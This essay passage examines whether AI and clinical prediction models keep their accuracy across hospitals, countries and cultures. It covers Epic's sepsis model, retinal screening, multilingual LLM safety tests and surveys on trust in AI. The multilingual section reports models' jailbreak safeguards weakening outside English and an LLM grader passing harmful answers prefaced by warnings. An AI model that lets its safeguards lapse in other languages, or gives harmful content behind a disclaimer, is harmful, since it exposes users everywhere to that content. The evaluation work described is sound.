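Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, and doctors can treat it much better if they catch it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American vendor of hospital record software, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually measure such a model's performance by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't. Random scores would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its model.

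Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 stays at their hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of the stays. The model raised an alarm in 18 per cent of all stays but still missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis. Only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis were both flagged by the model and not given antibiotics in time, and these are the patients an early warning could help most. The Michigan team also defined sepsis differently from Epic, so not all of the gap is evidence that the model behaved differently in Michigan.

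A larger study in 2023 avoided that complication by comparing nine American hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters. The University of Michigan's summary, *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained the figures for each hospital. The AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. About 12 per cent of patients had sepsis at the two hospitals where the model scored lowest, compared with 4 or 5 per cent at the two where it scored highest.

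All of this concerns the first version of the model, which more than a hundred organisations were still using in August 2025. In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, all of which had adjusted it this way. For a fair comparison, they set the alarm threshold at each site to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

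| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold score | Specificity | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

A smaller share of alarms were correct in Michigan than at MetroHealth, although sepsis was more than twice as common in Michigan and the calculation about rare conditions would therefore predict a larger share. This was because the model wrongly flagged 17 per cent of Michigan's patients without sepsis and only 4 per cent of MetroHealth's. If the rate had been 4 per cent in Michigan too, about 39 per cent of its alarms would have been correct. A hospital that knew how common sepsis was among its own patients, but took the error rates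 from somewhere else, would have badly misjudged how many of its alarms were correct.

Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the spread. The model seems better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive at the emergency department than sepsis that begins on a ward, and the hospitals that treat the most complicated cases see more of the latter. It also can't make accurate predictions in the first hour without a blood count, and hospitals differ in how quickly they get one. In Michigan, 30 per cent of the patients with sepsis met the criteria for sepsis before the model could produce a usable score. Nobody could find that failure by inspecting the model, because it comes from how fast a laboratory works.

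The threshold scores didn't carry over either. A hospital that copied Emory's setting of 37 when it needed Michigan's 14 would miss many more cases than it expected. Software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays has the same problem. According to *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (2025), the World Health Organization recommends running studies to set the threshold for each population and context. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond overall accuracy* that geography, clinical setting and software version can also affect how well a threshold works.

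The new sepsis model did, however, beat the old one at all four sites and at every threshold. A hospital choosing between the two versions could have relied on a comparison from another city, though not on the performance figures measured there.

### Photographs of the eye

Diabetes can damage the retina, and people who aren't treated in time can go blind. Google built a system that looks for this damage in photographs of the back of the eye. Its results have carried over to new settings much better than the sepsis model's, although its introduction in Thai clinics went badly at first.

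For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that were trying out the system. In earlier tests it had been more than 90 per cent accurate. To protect that accuracy, its makers had designed it to reject poor photographs. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong. Slow internet connections delayed the rest. At one clinic, staff screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

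The fieldwork did not show that an AI system that worked in the laboratory became less accurate at reading Thai patients' eyes. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) measured the system's accuracy on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system caught 91 per cent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85 per cent for the retina specialists who checked the same images, and its specificity was about the same as theirs. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the clinic visits led the team to change its procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images before patients were sent elsewhere.

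*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, on a random sample of 4,537 of the roughly 600,000 patients the system had screened in Tamil Nadu, including at rural sites. For severe disease, sensitivity was 97.0 per cent and specificity 96.4 per cent. The system rated four severe cases as moderate, but moderate cases also get a referral, so every patient with severe disease was sent to a doctor. In earlier American, French, Thai and Indian studies of the same system, sensitivity ranged from 87 to 99 per cent and specificity from 85 to 99 per cent. Some of that spread comes from differences in the conditions and thresholds tested.

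Several of Brant's co-authors work for Google, and the study left out photographs on which three graders couldn't agree, which may have removed some of the hardest cases. The study is still good evidence that accuracy can carry over from one country to another. It also shows the effect of rarity in practice. Only 3.7 per cent of the patients had severe disease, so just 51 per cent of the alarms for it were correct, despite the excellent error rates.

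Rejected photographs are still a problem. The system rejected 20.9 per cent of the Indian images as unusable, while the human graders rejected only 13.1 per cent. It rejected about a third of the images from patients over 60, against 15 per cent of those from younger patients. The accuracy figures exclude the images it rejected, so the 97 per cent sensitivity doesn't cover patients who got no result because their photographs were unusable.

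One likely reason this system has worked better in new settings than the sepsis model is that its makers trained it partly on images from Indian hospitals. Another is that the two systems use different kinds of data. A damaged retina looks much the same in Madurai and in Paris, but the first sepsis model used hospital records of what doctors had done, including whether they had given antibiotics, and doctors' habits differ from one hospital to the next.

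### "No such thing as a validated prediction model"

Using images doesn't guarantee that a result will hold elsewhere, however. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicted hip fractures from X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers matched patients on age, sex, weight, pain and falls, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner, its manufacturer and how urgently a doctor had ordered the scan, it fell to 0.52. The model had apparently learned a lot about which scanners hospitals use for people with broken hips and how urgently doctors order their scans. It would be of little use in a new hospital that scans everyone on the same machine.

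Van Calster and colleagues use cases like this to argue that nobody should ever call a medical prediction model "validated", for three reasons.

Patients differ from place to place, even when hospitals apply the same rules about whom to include. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26 per cent of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10 per cent at the other centres. The variation among patients also matters, because models rank similar people less accurately. When researchers tested 104 models of heart disease risk on new patients, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and about a third of the drop occurred because the new patients were more alike.

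Measurements also differ between settings, because scanners and laboratory kits come from different manufacturers and clinicians ask different questions. Among 40 clinicians who examined women with ovarian tumours, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from none to about 20 per cent, partly because some clinicians asked more carefully and partly because they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. A model that learned from careless measurements can even perform worse when it is given more careful ones.

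Patients and measurements also change over time. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In Great Britain and Ireland in 2001, it predicted that 5.6 per cent of patients would die, and 4.1 per cent did. By 2011 it predicted 7.6 per cent, and the true figure was 2.8 per cent. It was still about as good at ranking patients by risk, which is what AUROC measures, so anyone who checked only AUROC would have missed the problem. Using a model can also make it look less accurate, because if doctors act on a warning and save the patient, the warning will look like a mistake.

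These are good reasons not to trust a single outside test, but the slogan makes a stronger claim. Van Calster and colleagues consider a model that has done well in dozens of places, with recent data and little variation. They agree that this would be reassuring, but say there would still be no complete guarantee for the next hospital. That is also true of bridges and vaccines, yet people still accept that a vaccine can be tested. It is more useful to ask how much results vary between places, which researchers can measure.

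Test results sometimes vary widely between settings. Researchers tested a model for predicting Covid-19 deaths on patient groups from 16 countries. The results suggest that deaths at a new hospital could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly twice the number the model predicted. In other cases the variation is modest. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) reviews six models for reading medical images, all of which did worse on outside data, though mostly only slightly. Patel and colleagues found that Epic's model for predicting which patients will deteriorate had an average AUROC of 0.79 in outside tests, close to the 0.80 from Epic's own sites. Individual results still ranged from 0.63 in one group of Covid patients to 0.85 at one hospital in Connecticut. The average is therefore much more useful to Epic, which sells to many hospitals, than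 to a single hospital, where the model could perform far worse.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend that hospitals test a model locally before using it and keep checking it afterwards. Wong and colleagues also recommend local testing, as do Patel and colleagues. Some laws go further and set requirements about local data, but a hospital would have reason to test locally even without a law.

### The same chatbot in ten languages

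Language models raise the question in a new form, because a developer can release one model in a hundred countries on the same day. The model may also behave differently in each language, since developers have far more training text in English than in Telugu and often do most of their safety work in English.

AI safety institutes and similar public bodies from eight countries and the European Union tested this together. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how they translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages, including French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to talk a model out of its rules. The institutes gave the prompts to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and human reviewers judged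 whether each response was acceptable, meaning that it was relevant and didn't help anyone do harm.

On average, 85 per cent of one model's responses were acceptable and 74 per cent of the other's (the institutes did not reveal which was which). Results tended to be slightly worse in other languages than in English, including widely used ones such as Mandarin and Japanese, but in every language they stayed within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. Safeguards against attempts to get round a model's rules were the weakest, particularly outside English. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages, with a gap between English and the best language of about 8 per cent for one model and 14 per cent for the other. The Canadian team ran a smaller set of prompts in Cantonese and found no significant difference from English in how often the models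 gave unacceptable responses.

So a safety result in English is a fair first guess about another language, but it doesn't replace testing in that language. The figures are also rough, because the institutes mostly used a single run per language, with few reviewers, and some of the translated prompts still contained English names or references to Japanese celebrities. But when a model's responses in English and another language got different verdicts, the reason was a real difference in content, rather than the reviewers' subjectivity, more than 80 per cent of the time.

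The exercise can't show whether the gap has narrowed in the newest models, because both models it covered date from 2024 and developers have since released much stronger ones. Some problems have probably shrunk. Both models sometimes mixed languages or produced nonsense, especially in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, and a model that is better at those languages should do so less. Safeguards are less certain to improve on their own, because a model that understands a language better also understands harmful requests in it better. One hopeful result is that the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on the same kind of prompt in one language, so a large gap depends on what the developer did and isn't an unavoidable feature of the language.

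The test itself also depended on language. Because human reviewers are expensive, developers often use another language model to grade responses, and the institutes tried this alongside their human reviewers. The model and the reviewers disagreed on more than 5 per cent of responses in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 per cent in Japanese. They usually disagreed about responses that began with a warning but then gave harmful information, which the grading model accepted because of the warning. A developer who had checked the automatic grader only in English could therefore get misleading scores in Japanese, even though the chatbot had not changed.

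### When the right answer is different

The right response to a translated prompt can depend on where the reader lives. Cantonese speakers live in many places with different laws and customs, so the Canadian team judged every response as a reader in Hong Kong would. The grading model didn't adapt to the regional context, and it treated some deliberately public information as private. Vij and colleagues report that the models avoided blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, because bluntness would seem impolite in those languages. Counting sentences like "I can't help with that" would therefore underestimate how often the models refused.

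Aida Davani and colleagues built a dataset called D3CODE (2024) by asking more than 4,000 people in 21 countries how offensive they found a set of English sentences. The ratings varied substantially between regions, and translation could not explain the differences because everybody read the same words. The researchers linked the variation partly to the raters' moral values, which differ within countries as well as between them.

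This is a problem for a benchmark, a standard test with one answer key. Suppose a company tests its comment filter on 1,000 comments, and most raters in Norland judge 150 of them differently from most raters in Sudland. If the key comes from Norland's raters, a filter that matches it scores 100 per cent, but most Sudlanders would say it is wrong about 150 comments. A filter that matched the judgements of most Sudlanders would score 85 per cent. Raising the score on those 150 comments would therefore make the filter worse for most Sudlanders. Pooling the raters doesn't help, because the key then follows whichever country supplied more of them.

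When people in different countries disagree, the same answer may still be right for all of them, so writing a separate answer key for each country isn't always the remedy. Van Calster and colleagues describe an experiment in which seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on only 52. Each patient either had pneumonia or didn't, so some of the radiologists were wrong whenever they disagreed. If a hospital's radiologists tend to diagnose pneumonia too often, the hospital doesn't need an AI system that does the same.

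Whether the correct label for an offensive comment varies by country depends on what the filter is for. If the purpose is to spare readers from comments that upset them, the readers' reactions largely decide the right answer, and it differs between countries where readers react differently. If the purpose is to stop people from inciting violence against a minority, the majority's reaction may be the wrong guide. A country where most people find such comments harmless could be the one that needs the filter most, and raters from the minority might be better informed than a representative sample of the population. Country averages can't show which raters are right, so somebody has to decide what the benchmark should measure.

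### What does the test measure?

In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach explain that researchers can't directly observe a quality such as a person's socioeconomic status. They have to infer it from something they can observe, such as income, and the inference rests on assumptions that may be wrong. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures what it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach break this down into narrower questions, such as whether the test covers the whole quality, whether it agrees with other accepted measures, whether it predicts what it ought to predict, and what happens when people start to use it. The same questions apply to surveys of how much people trust AI.

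The argument over the sepsis model's accuracy was partly about what sepsis is and when it starts. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers behind the 2021 test, explains that Epic identified cases from hospitals' billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted on it, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one American health authorities use, and ignored scores from after a clinician had stepped in. Singh's complaint was that Epic had built a model to predict when clinicians recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

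Billing codes can also be a valid measure in one place and not in another. Hospitals bill differently, as Singh pointed out, so the same code may pick out somewhat different patients in two cities. If two hospitals each tested the model against their own codes and got the same score, the model might still have been better at finding sepsis in one hospital than in the other.

Even when everyone agrees on a definition, a test result can depend heavily on what researchers count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) points out that many researchers count one result per patient, although the model produces a new score every few minutes. For the updated model at Emory, Wong and colleagues calculated an AUROC of 0.90 when they counted one result per hospital encounter and 0.76 when they counted each prediction separately. The model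 did better at Emory than at Oregon by the first method, but worse by the second. A manager who wants to know which patients to watch this week might reasonably prefer the first figure, while a nurse deciding whether to respond to an alarm needs something more like the second.

The same questions apply to language models, where the quality being measured is often vaguer. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, give the example of a model that writes "I may be wrong" while its confidence bears little relation to how often it is right. This model would score well on a test that looked for humble phrases. Vij and colleagues suggest that a set of prompts can have construct validity without being fully representative. On Jacobs and Wallach's view, that is too generous, because leaving out part of what safety means in a country is itself a failure of validity.

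One of the Telugu responses was to a prompt asking whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's biological parent, which is private information. The model replied with several lines of meaningless Telugu, then switched to English and explained, twice, where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born. The institutes had added a "not applicable" label for responses that didn't fit their categories. Without such a label, simply counting harmful responses would have made the model look cautious when it had only failed to understand the question.

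## Do people in different cultures expect different things of a trustworthy AI system?

Readers in two countries can want different things from the same comment filter. If they also want different things from a medical or banking system before they will call it trustworthy, that would support the standards claim, which holds that what a system must do to deserve trust differs between settings. It would not establish the claim, because people can expect more or less of a system than trustworthiness requires. So we need to know whether expectations differ between cultures, and whether any such difference changes what trustworthiness requires.

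### Translating "trust"

Anyone who asks people in several countries about trust must first translate the word. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* takes two examples from the ethicist Cornelius Ewuoso. In Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria, translators use "gbekele" for trust, but the word means dependability. In Tswana, a language of southern Africa, they use "tshepa", which means an expectation that others will behave responsibly. Yoruba speakers asked whether they trust a chatbot would therefore be judging something close to whether it works, while Tswana speakers would be judging whether it behaves responsibly, which Ryan would say no chatbot can do.

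Experts disagree on these translations, though. *African Perspectives of Trustworthy AI* (Eke, Wakunuma and colleagues, 2025) translates the Yoruba word as "dependence" and the Tswana word as "confidence in someone". "Dependence" describes the person who trusts, whereas the other translation from Yoruba, "dependability", describes the person who is trusted. The same list includes the Zulu "ithemba", which covers hope as well as trust, and the Igbo "ntụkwasị obi", which literally means placing one's heart in someone. In Goethe-Institut's *Trust and Trade*, Kingsley Omeihe explains the Igbo phrase as faith in a person's reliability or abilities, or as knowing one another's expectations.

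English also uses "trust" in several senses, since a speaker can trust a ladder, trust in God, and trust that you had a pleasant journey. The translations support the claim about meaning, but they are weak evidence that Yoruba and Tswana speakers hold AI systems to different standards. People can care about a distinction that their language doesn't mark with separate words. For example, English has no everyday word for the day after tomorrow, but English speakers still make plans for it. Researchers would have to ask people directly to find out what they demand of AI.

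### A survey of Africans who work with AI

*Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI*, by Lameck Amugongo, Nicola Bidwell and Joseph Mwatukange, reports a 2023 survey of Africans' views on trust in AI. The researchers circulated a questionnaire at two workshops on trust and AI, one in Namibia and one in Ghana, and among their contacts at African companies and institutions. They received 166 replies and kept the 157 from people who had grown up in Africa. These respondents came from 25 countries and either worked with AI or studied it. About nine in ten had a university degree, and 46 were working outside Africa. Most of the 36 questions asked how far respondents agreed with a statement or how far they would trust AI with a particular job. An open question asked what trust meant to them.

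Respondents were more willing to trust AI to prepare for severe weather or translate between languages than to help a bank decide on a loan, an employer choose staff or a government identify criminals. The researchers attributed this difference to the use of personal data. The questionnaire's wording may also have contributed, since it described the bank's system as predicting how long the applicant would live.

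Respondents overwhelmingly agreed that no one makes it on their own and that we must always consider our families, neighbours and colleagues. Most also said that the community they grew up in guided their values. They were divided over the statement that everyone has the right to do whatever they want without considering how the community might judge them. Slightly more than half of those from Namibia and South Africa agreed with it, while 83 per cent of those from Zambia disagreed, as did 60 per cent from Ethiopia and 52 per cent from Nigeria. These percentages don't support the idea of a single African view of the individual and the community, though some of them may come from only a handful of people.

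People with higher qualifications were also more likely to see reasons to worry about AI. Of the 111 respondents who lived in Africa, 76 (68 per cent) would trust AI systems that a local doctor or a national hospital used, compared with 16 of the 46 who worked elsewhere (35 per cent). Amugongo and colleagues suggest that people abroad had heard more about racial bias in medicine, and that respondents who still live where they grew up may have known their local doctor for years.

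Moving away shouldn't matter this much if the culture people grew up in determined what they trust. Those who had moved agreed more strongly than those who stayed that African traditions guided their values, so they hadn't simply shed that culture. But the two groups may have differed before anyone moved. They were also picturing different doctors and hospitals, so part of the gap could be a sensible response to a different health service.

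The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. Many people in Norway or Peru would also agree that no one succeeds on their own, and without asking them, the study can't show which answers are distinctively African. The respondents were also far more educated than most Africans, many had come to the survey through events about trust in AI, and the questions were in English. Amugongo and colleagues call the study exploratory and describe questionnaires as a weak way to learn how people understand trust.

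### When sincere effort counts for more than proven competence

Ewuoso's own account of trust predicts more specific differences. It comes from African communitarian philosophy, in which people become persons through their relationships with others. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* summarises trust on this account as a relationship in which both people are vulnerable. The person who trusts is optimistic that the other will act with goodwill, and the other shows that he is willing to do what she expects. She needs to believe that he will act in her best interest and try to meet her expectations, but she does not need to be certain that he can do the job. She judges his intentions from her own dealings with him and from what she has learned indirectly.

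Some of the survey's respondents described trust in this way. A commerce student defined it as having faith that someone will do their best, even if the outcome is not what either side wanted. But an engineer who listed what trust requires put capability first, before goodwill. "Ability" was also one of the most common words in the answers, although some respondents used it to mean the ability to accept advice without too many questions.

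A diagnostic tool is a hard case for this view. Suppose a team of Sudlanders spends three years in the villages of one district, asks people what they need, and builds a program that detects tuberculosis from the sound of a cough. Everyone on the team wants to help, but the program misses four cases in ten. Sincere effort can't be enough to make the program trustworthy, because a villager whose tuberculosis it missed is ill and infectious whatever the team intended, and she has grounds to complain.

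Ewuoso does not have to accept this result. On this account, people can trust without being certain of the other party's abilities, and nobody who trusts is ever certain, in any culture. A team with goodwill towards the villagers would also find out how many cases its program misses, tell them, and withdraw it if it did more harm than good. If the team never checked, it has not really tried. The program itself can neither try nor care, so the account can apply only to the people behind it, which is also where Ryan wanted to place trust.

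The relational account does matter when two tools are equally accurate. Suppose the team improves its program until it misses one case in ten, the same as a foreign company's product, so a buyer comparing error rates would see no difference. When the team learns of a missed case, it visits the family, explains the mistake and changes the program. The company refers helpline callers to its terms of use. The engineer in the survey thought that anyone who fails should give adequate reasons and have backups ready, and by that standard only the team deserves the villagers' trust.

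*Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care*, another of Ewuoso's papers, argues that patients should decide whether and how AI enters their care. If accuracy alone decides whether doctors may use a system, the paper argues, medicine is still paternalistic, with a machine in place of a person. It adds that a patient who agrees to the system accepts some of the responsibility if it gets something wrong. This second claim is harder to accept, because a villager whose only alternative is a day's bus ride to a doctor has not chosen very freely, and the developers know far more than she does about how their program fails.

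*Promoting Responsible Use of AI in African Healthcare* raises a concern that applies even to accurate systems. In the sub-Saharan view it describes, being a moral agent involves entering into relationships of identity and solidarity with other members of the community. A clinic that relies too heavily on machine learning could damage the relationship between patient and clinician, even if diagnoses improve. How much this matters depends on whether patients already have a clinician. A village without a doctor has no such relationship to lose, and a program that correctly sends people to hospital might help them form one with the staff there.

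### Trust in AI as a moral relationship

*Beyond Abstract Compliance* turns these ideas into a proposal for developers. It treats trust in AI as a moral relationship between the people who live with a system and the people who build, run and regulate it, and denies that a system becomes trustworthy by complying with legal, ethical and technical standards. Its four principles are communitarianism, respect for others, integrity, and design publicity. Developers would work with a community over a long period instead of consulting it once, and would record whom they had consulted and how they had built those people's values into the system. They would keep existing tools such as fairness tests, because replacing them all is not feasible.

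An auditor could check such a record, so the proposal is more practical than talk of moral relationships might suggest. But the record would show only that developers had listened. To know whether the system works, the villagers would still need somebody to count the cases it missed. Developers also have to decide who speaks for the community. Amugongo and colleagues point out that communal values and people's sense of their own status can stop them from voicing concerns. A young woman may not want to contradict her elders at a village meeting, even though the system will make decisions about her too.

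Much of the proposal's evidence weakens its contrast between African and Western ethics. The proposal finds communitarian ideas in Confucian China, Russia and Latin America, and in two American philosophers, Michael Sandel and Michael Walzer. It also draws on feminist ethics of care. Baier's theory of trust, which emphasizes goodwill and vulnerability, is much closer to Ewuoso's than to Hardin's.

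Eke, Wakunuma and colleagues defend the standards claim more directly. They keep all seven of the European Commission's requirements and add that an AI system in Africa should be usable, accessible, affordable, adaptable to local contexts and free from colonial tendencies. To check for colonial tendencies, they would ask which data went into the system, who made the critical design decisions, and who controls the data and the algorithm. They also think privacy in Africa belongs to the group before it belongs to the individual.

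Apart from the point about privacy, these additions have little to do with culture in the sense of shared values. Affordability matters because of people's incomes, and control over data matters because of history. *Navigating algorithm bias in AI* traces mistrust of foreign technology in Africa to past exploitation, and people anywhere with the same past could reasonably be just as wary. Brookings' *Rebuilding trust in governance in Africa* makes a similar argument about politics. Fewer than half of the people in 30 African surveys say their president can be trusted. The essay attributes this to the failure of national institutions, though some scholars would treat it as a fact about African society. If the essay is right, better courts and police would raise trust in the president without any change in values.

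### Control and connection in the United States and China

Comparative studies avoid the African survey's main weakness by asking more than one group the same questions. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) started from cultural psychology's distinction between independent and interdependent models of the self. People with an independent model see themselves as separate from their surroundings and want to influence them, while people with an interdependent model see themselves as connected to their surroundings and adjust to them. Earlier research had found the independent model more common among European Americans and the interdependent model more common among Chinese people, with African Americans drawing on both.

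The main study had 127 European American, 105 African American and 116 Chinese respondents. Each read about one of six imagined systems, such as an AI that manages a home or monitors endangered species, and rated how important it was to have control over it and to feel a connection with it. They then chose between nine pairs of descriptions of their ideal AI. The averages imply that these shares of each group chose the following options:

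| The ideal AI | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| needs care from people as well as giving it | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| behaves differently across different situations | 33% | 40% | 89% |
| interacts with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

These differences are large, and the fourth row seems to concern trustworthiness itself. Two thirds of European Americans wanted an AI system to behave consistently across situations, but only 11 per cent of Chinese respondents did. The two groups may only have read the question differently, rather than disagreeing about the bare minimum. Reliability means regularly doing what people expect, which can involve behaving differently in different situations. A good teacher, for example, reliably treats a shy pupil differently from a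 boisterous one.

Ratings of control differed much less than ratings of connection. On a scale from 1 to 5, the published figures imply average ratings for control of about 4.2 among European Americans and 3.7 among Chinese respondents, and for connection of about 2.6 and 3.8. Chinese respondents therefore wanted both control and connection about equally, while European Americans cared mainly about control.

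Other research supports this. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024) analysed about a million social media discussions and found that Chinese users tended to treat chatbots and voice assistants as a source of enjoyment and write about them positively. American users saw them more as tools and had mixed feelings. In both countries, though, people felt more positive about systems they perceived as warm. Barnes, Zhang and Valenzuela (2024), in *AI and Culture*, conclude from a review of recent research that individualists may be more likely to see AI as something outside themselves that intrudes on their autonomy.

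This evidence is about what people like, which is not the same as what they require. Someone can want an assistant to be charming without feeling let down if it isn't. The groups that Ge and colleagues compared differed in age and gender as well as culture. The Chinese respondents were 32 on average and 70 per cent were men, while the European Americans were 40 on average and about half were men.

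### Differences within countries

People within each group also disagreed with one another. Differences between the three groups accounted for only 5 per cent of the variation in how much people valued control, and 17 per cent in how much they valued connection. The rest came from differences among people in the same group and from the noise that any questionnaire produces. Ge and colleagues warn against treating the groups as uniform, and point out that some regions of China are more independent in outlook than others.

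This is a problem for anyone who uses national scores to predict what a person will expect. The best-known scores come from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who rated countries on dimensions such as individualism, at first using surveys of IBM employees. According to Ge and colleagues, studies of culture and computing use Hofstede's frameworks more often than any others. A national score is an average, so it can be useful to a company that must choose one default setting for a whole country, but it is a poor guide to any particular user. African Americans chose an AI with feelings almost twice as often as European Americans did, a difference that a single score for the United States would also hide.

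National stereotypes about trust can be the opposite of the truth. The Japanese social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi argued in the 1990s that Americans trust each other more than Japanese people do, though one might expect more trust in a group-minded society. He distinguished trust, which relies on another person's good intentions, from assurance, which relies on their incentives. In one of his examples, an imaginary device in someone's throat would release a thousand needles if she broke a promise. Other people could count on her to keep her word without needing to trust her.

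In Yamagishi's surveys, Americans expressed more trust in people in general than Japanese respondents did, while Japanese respondents saw more benefit in dealing with others through personal connections. He argued that people in stable, closed groups know that a member who cheats will suffer for it, so they have plenty of assurance inside the group and little reason to learn how to judge strangers.

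Yamagishi studied trust between people, and applying his distinction between assurance and general trust to AI is speculative. People used to assurance might want to know who will pay if a system fails, while people used to general trust might ask whether its makers are honest. If so, a company could satisfy the first group by accepting legal liability and the second by publishing its test results, without changing the software. His explanation depends on how groups reward and punish their members, so it predicts that an American who moved into a close-knit group would come to rely on assurance too.

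### What goes with trust in twelve countries

Two or three groups are too few to show whether a pattern is general. Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues (2026), in *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries*, surveyed 11,259 people on six continents in autumn 2024, all of whom already used AI or similar technology. Respondents rated their trust in AI from 1 to 7, and the national averages ran from 3.0 in Ireland to 4.5 in South Africa and 4.6 in Brazil. These averages are hard to compare, because people in different countries may use the scale differently. But the researchers mainly wanted to know who within each country trusted AI more, and whether the answer was the same everywhere.

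In all twelve countries, people trusted AI more if they had a positive attitude towards it and if they felt that new technology brought them closer to people who mattered to them. Confidence in one's ability to learn to use AI predicted trust in nine countries, but not in Finland, Ireland or Japan. A sense of autonomy, meaning the feeling that technology did not make them do things against their will, was associated with more trust in Ireland, Finland and Poland but less in South Africa. Feeling competent with technology predicted trust only in South Africa.

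The results that held in all twelve countries are more reliable than those that held in only some. A predictor can be statistically significant in one country and not in another because the samples differ in size. Confidence in learning to use AI was a slightly stronger predictor in Ireland (0.10 on a standardised scale) than in Portugal (0.07), but only the Portuguese result was significant, because it came from 1,312 people and the Irish one from 340. The evidence that competence predicts trust is weaker still. The researchers tested it 36 times, for trust in AI, in AI companies and in social media companies in each country, and got two significant results, about as many as chance alone would produce.

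The Irish result for autonomy is too strong to dismiss in this way. Cvetkovic and colleagues suggest that it may reflect Ireland's shift towards self-expression values. But Australia and the United States also score high on those values, and autonomy did not predict trust in AI in either country. The researchers caution against attributing a national result to a single factor.

Even the solid results show little about what a system must do to deserve trust. Unsurprisingly, people who expect AI to benefit society also trust it. Cvetkovic and colleagues suggest that companies could increase trust by designing technology that helps people feel connected, though they also warn about trusting AI too much. A medical chatbot that made its users feel closer to their friends might win more trust without giving better advice.

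People's willingness to accept AI depends on its role as well as their country. In *Who lets AI take over?*, Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) analysed answers that 30,994 people in 35 countries gave in 2023. People were most willing to accept AI as a companion, followed by a mental health adviser, a teacher for their children and, last, a doctor. The statement about companions mentioned support with day-to-day tasks, so some respondents may have imagined an assistant rather than a friend.

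Willingness still differed between countries by nearly 30 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for personal factors such as optimism, anxiety, loneliness and trust in online information. The remaining difference can't be attributed to culture alone, because it also includes the effects of everything else that differs between countries, such as how long people wait to see a human doctor and how good that doctor is likely to be.

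### From what people expect to what they are owed

Even if better studies removed all these doubts and showed that most Sudlanders expect something of AI systems that most Norlanders do not, it would still be an open question whether the systems owe Sudlanders something different.

People can expect too little of an AI system. None of the respondents to the African survey mentioned bias when they described trust. Amugongo and colleagues connect this with public debate in Africa, which has concentrated on privacy and data protection. But a Namibian patient is owed a program that can recognise a rash on dark skin, whether or not she has heard of biased data. Similarly, even if people in a region with few doctors are glad of any medical AI they can get, the developer isn't entitled to a higher error rate.

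Expectations can also be unjust, like the Sudland custom of refusing loans to married women unless their husbands agree. A survey of the whole population would mostly record the views of people who lose nothing from it.

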